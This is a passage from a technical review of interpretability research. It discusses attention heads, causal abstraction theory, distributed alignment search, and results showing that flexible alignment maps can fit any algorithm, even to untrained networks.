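Without the three heads, the model's direct answers are at chance, but it still performs well if it can write out its reasoning first. Minegishi and colleagues conclude that written reasoning uses a pathway that doesn't depend on these heads.

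The heads may only pass on the chosen letter rather than recognise the pattern. The patching experiment swapped the positions of the two options, which changed the right answer from "A" to "B", so both kinds of head would look equally important. The strongest head is close to the end of the network, which fits the simpler explanation that it passes on the letter. The result with written reasoning would then be less surprising, because other heads could copy the choice from the text.

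Results on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that the model answers with a coloured grid, suggest that the three heads do more than pass on a letter. Zeroing them reduced the share of correct cells more than zeroing three random heads did, and the same was true of the strongest heads in Gemma-4-31B. But most heads had almost no effect in the original patching experiment, so random heads are a weak comparison. Three heads that mattered for an unrelated task would have been a better one.

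Losing these heads would probably hurt a model's direct answers on a new task that depends on visual patterns, but the effect on answers that follow written reasoning is unpredictable. Written reasoning can also greatly change how intact models perform. On the pattern task, GPT-5.4-mini went from 32% to 83% and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 43% to 100% when they reasoned in writing.

Having a model write out its reasoning may also make its circuits more consistent. Sun found that this raised both accuracy and circuit stability in two models on questions about sports. But the subtasks were random divisions of one dataset, so the stability scores measured how much circuits varied between samples, not whether the same circuit would work on a different kind of question.

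The arithmetic forecasts probably have the same limit, because de Varda and colleagues scored neurons just before the first token of a direct answer. A low loading on "forty-four plus twenty-two" suggests that the model will answer incorrectly if it answers immediately. If the model first rewrote the problem as "44 + 22", it might use the numeric circuit.

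## Whether causal abstraction theory can identify the right units

Researchers have proposed heads, neurons and subspaces as the places where a network stores the variables of an algorithm. Causal abstraction theory defines what must be true for such a proposal to be correct. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) uses the theory as a common language for many methods, including activation patching, path patching, sparse autoencoders and distributed alignment search (DAS). The theory is therefore the best candidate for settling which units are right, if any theory can.

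### When a network implements an algorithm

Causal abstraction theory compares two causal models. A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others. The low-level model is the network, whose variables are its activations. The high-level model is the algorithm that a researcher thinks the network uses. An intervention fixes a variable at some value and recomputes the variables that depend on it, as patching does.

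The researcher also needs a map τ that translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and a map ω that does the same for interventions. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if

$$\tau(\text{Run}(L_i)) = \text{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

for every intervention i in a chosen set. L is the network, H is the algorithm, and the subscripts mark the intervention on each. In other words, patching the network and translating the result must give the same state as translating the patch and running the algorithm. Interchange-intervention accuracy measures how often this holds for the final answer.

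Beckers and Halpern proposed a stricter version, called constructive abstraction, in 2019. Each variable of the algorithm gets its own set of neurons, with no overlap between sets, and a separate function computes each variable's value from its set. Some neurons may belong to no set.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give an example based on judging whether two pairs of objects have the same relation. The algorithm works out B₁ (whether the first pair matches) and B₂ (whether the second pair matches), and answers "true" if B₁ and B₂ are equal. In a simplified version of their network, every input is 0 or 1 and there are four hidden neurons:

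$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$$
$$h_3 = \text{ReLU}(x_3 - x_4) \qquad h_4 = \text{ReLU}(x_4 - x_3)$$

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ equals h₃ + h₄. The first pair matches when h₁ and h₂ are both 0, so B₁ maps to these two neurons and B₂ maps to the other two.

In the input (1, 1, 0, 1), only the first pair matches, so the answer is "false". If we patch B₁ from (0, 1, 0, 0), where the first pair doesn't match, the algorithm has two false values, which are equal, so its answer becomes "true". In the network, the same patch changes h₁ and h₂ from (0, 0) to (0, 1), which makes both sums 1, and the answer is also "true". Patching h₁ alone would change nothing, because h₁ detects only one of the two ways in which the pair can differ. The unit for B₁ in this network is therefore a pair of neurons.

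Variables in trained networks rarely have their own sets of neurons. Distributed abstraction therefore allows an invertible change of coordinates φ in each layer, then requires each variable to have its own set of the new coordinates. DAS is the case where φ is a rotation. For any φ, patching converts the activations to the new coordinates, swaps the variable's coordinates, and converts back. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) treats sparse autoencoders as another way of searching for an abstraction of the network.

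### What path patching over heads assumes

Wang and colleagues assign each role in the IOI circuit to its own group of heads, and they patch a head's whole output at once. This is a constructive abstraction with the extra restriction that all components of a head's output vector must go to the same variable. Path patching also saves a receiver's value from one patched run and inserts it into another, which Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues call a recursive interchange intervention. This controls which route the information takes, but the sender is still a whole head in its original coordinates.

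A researcher needs this assumption to use an edge's measured effect as evidence that a head holds a particular variable, but not to measure the effect itself.

The assumption is already hard to maintain for the IOI circuit, whose S-Inhibition heads carry two signals, one for the position of the repeated name and one for the name itself. If the algorithm treats these as separate variables, both map to the same heads, so dividing up whole heads can't give each variable its own set. Wang and colleagues got around this by choosing prompts that changed one signal but not the other. Merging the signals into a single variable would also avoid the problem, but the algorithm would then no longer describe how they differ.

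### Why any algorithm can fit any network

Distributed abstraction can separate two variables in one head, but the extra freedom causes a different problem. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a second system for the task with two pairs. It computes D₁, which is whether the first pair matches, and D₂, which is the final answer. It works out D₂ from all four inputs in a single step and copies it to the output. Nothing reads D₁. Most people would say that this system doesn't use the algorithm that compares B₁ with B₂. But a researcher can define new coordinates:

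$$B_1 = D_1 \qquad\qquad B_2 = (D_1 \text{ equals } D_2)$$

This change is invertible, because D₂ is true exactly when B₁ equals B₂. On the input (1, 1, 0, 1), D₁ is true and D₂ is false, so B₁ is true and B₂ is false. If we set B₁ to false and convert back, D₁ becomes false and D₂ becomes true, so the output is "true", which matches the algorithm. The patch works although D₁ has no effect on anything, because the conversion compares B₁ with B₂ and writes the result into D₂.

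Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that a map like this almost always exists. If φ can be any invertible function, then any algorithm for a task is a distributed abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Different inputs give different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
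- In every layer, some activation leads to each possible answer.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to give each variable its own and leave at least one spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues prove that the second condition holds with probability 1 for randomly initialised transformers, if one ignores rounding. The third can fail when a model's output layer can't make some token the top answer, though this seems to be rare in practice. The theorem covers patches of the kind DAS uses, whose values come from running the network on some input, possibly with earlier patches in place.

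The proof constructs φ one layer at a time. For one variable in one layer, it works roughly as follows:

1. Each activation that occurs naturally identifies its input. The map can therefore "look up" the input and calculate what value the variable should have.
2. The map recodes these activations so that every new coordinate, taken alone, identifies the input. A single real number can do this because there are only countably many natural activations.
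3. The variable gets one of these coordinates. Swapping it between two runs combines the source's code with the base's code. This combination normally doesn't occur naturally, and it contains enough information to work out the algorithm's answer after the patch.
4. The map still has to convert the new combination back into an activation, and nothing yet constrains which one. It picks an unused activation that makes the remaining layers give the algorithm's answer. There are uncountably many to choose from, so it never runs out.

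The algorithm's steps are therefore in the map, and the network only has to turn the chosen activation into an answer. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting. The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data, so they also tried to train some.

### Perfect scores from untrained networks

Their maps were reversible neural networks, which become more flexible with more layers. They first repeated the original DAS experiments with two pairs of objects. With rotations, accuracy fell sharply by the third layer, as it had in the original study. With a ten-layer reversible map, accuracy was near maximum in every layer, both for the algorithm that compares B₁ with B₂ and for a variant that computes only B₁ as a separate step. So the apparent location of the variables depended on the kind of map. The most complex map reached over 80%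 accuracy even in a randomly initialised network.

A third algorithm, which copies the first object and then computes the answer in one step, stayed at about 50% regardless of the map. The theorem implies that a suitable map should exist, and further tests suggested that the hidden layers did encode the first object. Sutter and colleagues think their reversible network was too small to learn the map.

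The IOI results are more striking. The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB ("A and B … A gave to") or ABBA ("A and B … B gave to"). Sutter and colleagues trained maps for the middle layer of Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The maps reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy in randomly initialised models of every size, although these models can't do the task.

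The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so it doesn't cover this case. An invertible map leaves unpatched activations unchanged, so it can't correct the model's ordinary answers. But swapping a coordinate between two prompts produces a new combination of coordinates, which the map can convert into an activation that gives the right answer. Interchange-intervention accuracy counts only the patched answers, so it can be perfect for a model that fails without a patch.

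Training did affect how complex the map had to be. Pythia-410M begins to learn IOI at around step 3,000. A map with eight layers was nearly perfect at every checkpoint, including before training. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training went on. Linear maps came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance. This suggests that training puts the variable into a form that is easier to read and change, which the eight-layer map's accuracy does not show.

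### Choosing which maps to allow

The results for Pythia-410M seem to favor allowing only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues lean toward this restriction for IOI but say they can't formally justify it. A linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even linear maps may add something the model doesn't do by itself.

Researchers also disagree over whether linear maps are enough. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that models encode some concepts non-linearly, such as the days of the week, which lie in a circle. Geiger, Harding and Icard reply that nobody has yet found a causal variable in a pretrained large language model that needs a non-linear map. The circle is compatible with both claims because it lies in a plane that a linear map can isolate, so a researcher can change Monday to Tuesday by swapping both of its coordinates. Some small recurrent networks trained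 to repeat a sequence are a better counterexample to the view that linear maps are enough. They store each symbol as a direction and its place as a size, so two symbols in different places can share a line.

Linear maps can mislead too. DAS found subspaces that seemed to work in large untrained networks, and the illusory direction that Makelov and colleagues found in an unused MLP layer was also linear.

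A less rigid approach weighs a map's accuracy against its complexity. The same issue arose earlier with probes trained to read a concept from a model's activations, because a powerful enough probe can learn the concept itself instead of showing that the model represents it. Researchers tried controlling for how much a probe could memorise, measuring accuracy at several levels of complexity, and preferring probes with short descriptions. Sutter and colleagues think this debate was never resolved, and there is no agreed way to trade accuracy against complexity for alignment maps either. A sensible minimum would be to train the same kind of map on an untrained network and report both scores. On IOI, this comparison would immediately reveal the problem with the eight-layer map.

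The most promising requirement is that the map should work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, their learned IOI map scored poorly, as one would expect if it had memorised how to produce particular answers. But Makelov and colleagues' illusory direction did work on new prompts, presumably because the pathway it exploited is available whatever the wording. Testing on new inputs can rule out memorised maps, but it can't show that the model normally uses the pathway that a patch activates.

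### What makes an abstraction explanatory

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem but draw a different conclusion. They define implementation broadly, so that a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network after an allowed change of coordinates. Even a very contrived map shows how to control the output, and they suggest that one could read the proof as a recipe for doing so. On this view, the system that computes D₁ and D₂ does implement the comparison of B₁ with B₂, at least in a minimal sense, but that fact explains very little about the system.

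They argue that an explanation needs to do more because researchers almost never want to understand only one fixed set of inputs. Researchers see only a sample of a model's behaviour, they may want to know how it will change with more training, and tasks rarely have exact boundaries. A good explanation should therefore help predict what happens in new cases.

Suppose a child correctly compares pairs of shapes and pairs of faces. If the child does this by working out whether each pair matches and then comparing the results, the same procedure should work for arrows pointing up and down, as long as the child can recognise whether the arrows match and pass on that result in the same form. If the child fails, the variable probably stood for something narrower than "these two things match". A contrived map gives no reason to expect success with arrows, because it was built around the original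 inputs. Geiger, Harding and Icard think a map is more likely to work on new inputs if it uses structures "native to how the system works".

They also give this as a partial reason for preferring linear maps, and cite Huang and colleagues, who successfully used subspaces found with DAS to predict correct answers. They are less convincing when they use Sutter and colleagues' experiments to suggest that contrived maps are hard to find. They say reversible networks could not learn the maps, but this was true only of the algorithm that copied the first object. On IOI, reversible networks learned perfect maps for untrained models.

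Their account does deal well with mistakes. A network might follow the matching algorithm except on one pair of different objects, which it treats as the same. A second algorithm that includes this exception would fit the network perfectly. The simpler algorithm fits slightly worse, but it explains the wrong answer as the network misrepresenting that pair as matching. It may also predict the network's behavior better on other inputs. The most accurate abstraction on the tested prompts therefore isn't always the one to use for predicting transfer.

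This standard is close to the definition of a unit of computation, but researchers can't use it to determine in advance which parts are native to a model. They still have to run experiments on new prompts and decide which prompts count as the same task.

### Finding the inputs on which an abstraction holds

A middling accuracy score could mean either that a unit is slightly wrong on all inputs or that it is exactly right on some and useless on others. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) try to distinguish these cases. They take prompts that the model answers correctly and patch between every pair in both directions. They link two prompts if both patches give the algorithm's answer. They then look for a large group, or bucket, in which at least 98% of pairs are linked, and train a classifier to predict which new prompts belong to it.

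Li and colleagues first tried this on GPT-2 small, after fine-tuning it to compute (o₁ and o₂) or o₃ for three true-or-false facts about a prompt. DAS found a place in layer 7 that seemed to hold the final answer, with an accuracy of 0.78. The largest bucket contained mostly prompts on which "o₁ and o₂" was false. On these prompts the answer is the same as o₃, so a unit that holds only o₃ looks like it holds the answer. They added "o₁ and o₂" to the algorithm as a variable and repeated the process, which then separated out o₁. This recovered the whole algorithm starting from only its output. They also showed that the model didn't use the equivalent formula (o₁ or o₃) and (o₂ or o₃).

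The second test used Gemma-2-2B-Instruct on lists of ten groups, each containing items such as a person, a container and a drink. The hypothesis was that the model answers "Who filled a cup?" by finding the position of the right group and then looking up the name. Li and colleagues tested this by patching the whole layer 15 activation at the end of the question. Only 24% of pairs had links, but the bucket showed that the position hypothesis worked for the first three groups and the last one, and failed for the six in between. Earlier research had found the same pattern by checking each position by hand.

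For new prompts, sorting by position alone gave a bucket in which 81% of pairs had links. A classifier that used sparse-autoencoder features raised this to 97%. This partly fills a gap in Rai and colleagues' work on clustering prompts, which left open how to assign a new prompt to a cluster. However, the new prompts came from the same distribution as the old ones, so it is unclear whether the classifier would recognise a new wording.

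The third test shows that high accuracy within a bucket can be misleading. Li and colleagues looked for a subspace of Llama-3.1-8B that holds the language people speak in a city, separately from other facts about the city. Accuracy was only 14.3% overall but about 98% within buckets of English-speaking or Spanish-speaking cities. Swapping the language between two English-speaking cities shouldn't change the answer, so a patch that did nothing would also pass. The high scores within buckets are therefore almost no evidence that the subspace represents language, and Li and colleagues conclude that it fails to do so in general.

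The method also needs a task, an algorithm and a candidate unit to start from. It can show where a proposed head or subspace stops playing its role, but it doesn't suggest which ones to test. So far, Li and colleagues have mostly tested algorithms with one variable at a time.

### Which changes of coordinates preserve a unit

The contrived maps work by mixing variables that the original system keeps apart. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, prove exactly when a change of coordinates avoids this. They start with a network whose coordinates are divided into blocks, each holding one variable of the algorithm. A change of coordinates preserves every constructive abstraction built on the blocks if it recodes each block separately, in any invertible way, and then optionally reorders the coordinates while keeping track of which block each one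 came from. Any other change breaks at least one of these abstractions.

Their example of an unsafe change starts with two binary variables, x₁ and x₂. It replaces x₁ with y₁, which is 1 if exactly one of x₁ and x₂ is 1, and sets y₂ = x₂. Reading x₁ now requires both new coordinates. Setting x₁ to 0 means copying y₂ into y₁, which is no longer an ordinary patch because the value to insert depends on the network's current state.

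The change from D₁ and D₂ to B₁ and B₂ fails for the same reason, because B₂ depends on both D₁ and D₂. If D₁ and D₂ are the true blocks, the theorem shows what is wrong with the contrived map. But a researcher who started with B₁ and B₂ as the blocks could use the same theorem to reject D₁ and D₂, so the theorem gives no reason to choose one pair over the other.

Larger blocks are safer but less informative. In the small network from the original DAS paper, a 20-degree rotation spreads two inputs over two neurons. If each neuron is a block, patching one neuron gives the wrong result. If both neurons form a single block, the rotation is harmless, but the researcher can no longer patch one input without the other. Similarly, a researcher who treats a whole head as a block does not need to know how the head encodes a variable, but cannot separate two variables inside it.

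In a small experiment with artificial data, Zaghw and colleagues also took an edit to one block of a reference autoencoder and transferred it to four others trained separately. The edit had nearly the intended effect in all four. But the researchers built the two-block structure into both the data and the autoencoders, so the experiment shows little about how to find blocks in a language model.

### Comparing models without describing the algorithm

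In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two models share an interpretation without having to propose an algorithm. They make variants of each model by changing components outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm the same. They then measure how well a linear map can convert one model's activations into another's. If two models use the same algorithm, each should be closer to its own variant than to the other model only about half the time. The score is 1 in that case and 0 if each model is always closer to its own variant.

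The test worked well on 600 small transformers that Sun and Toneva had built to check, by six known methods, whether a list is a permutation of the numbers 1 to 10. Pairs of models that used the same method had high scores. Pairs that sorted the list in different ways averaged 0.43, and pairs in which one model sorted and the other counted averaged 0.01.

On IOI, models from the same family (GPT-2 or Pythia) had high average scores, 0.73 in one family and 0.92 in the other, while the score between families was 0.13. This matches earlier findings that the two families have different IOI circuits. These scores are weaker evidence than the permutation results, because models in one family also share training data and a general design, which could make their activations similar even if their algorithms differ.

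The same test can compare two tasks in one model, which is closer to the problem of transfer. Sun and Toneva compared next-token prediction with part-of-speech tagging in GPT-2. The score was 0.48 over all tokens and clearly higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation. They had expected the higher scores because predicting these tokens depends mostly on grammar.

However, the test relies on earlier circuit searches to decide which components to change. On IOI, a search that missed an important head could produce "variants" that don't use the same algorithm. Sun and Toneva also use only linear comparisons, and they cite Sutter and colleagues' theorem to explain why the question becomes meaningless if every map is allowed. Although their test doesn't need a description of the algorithm, it still depends on assumptions about which components matter and which maps are reasonable.

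### What the theory can say about heads

Sutter and colleagues' theorem doesn't make claims about heads trivial, because it requires an unrestricted change of coordinates, which path patching over heads doesn't allow. If a researcher claims that certain heads hold the position of the repeated name, swapping those heads' outputs between prompts can show that the claim is wrong. In this respect, head patching's simplicity is an advantage over a more flexible search.

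A failed test doesn't show whether the fault lies with the heads or with the algorithm. The position might be in one direction within those heads, or the model might not compute it at all. Other explanations can also remain after a successful test, as Méloux and colleagues found when they listed rival explanations for tiny networks. Each test evaluates the algorithm, units and map together, so the researcher needs some other reason for choosing the units.

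The transformer's design provides part of that reason. Applying any invertible linear map to a head's value vectors, and adjusting its output weights to match, leaves the model's behavior unchanged. This generally doesn't work for a map that mixes two heads' value vectors, because each head has its own attention pattern. The architecture therefore sets boundaries between heads but no preferred coordinates for the value vectors within a head. Zaghw and colleagues assume blocks of this kind.

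This makes heads a more reasonable starting point than an arbitrary grouping of coordinates, but it doesn't show that a trained model puts one variable in each head. The same architecture allows a variable to occupy a single direction in a head or to be spread over several heads. To choose between these arrangements, a researcher has to add a preference for simple maps or for units that keep working on new prompts, and neither preference follows from the definition of causal abstraction.
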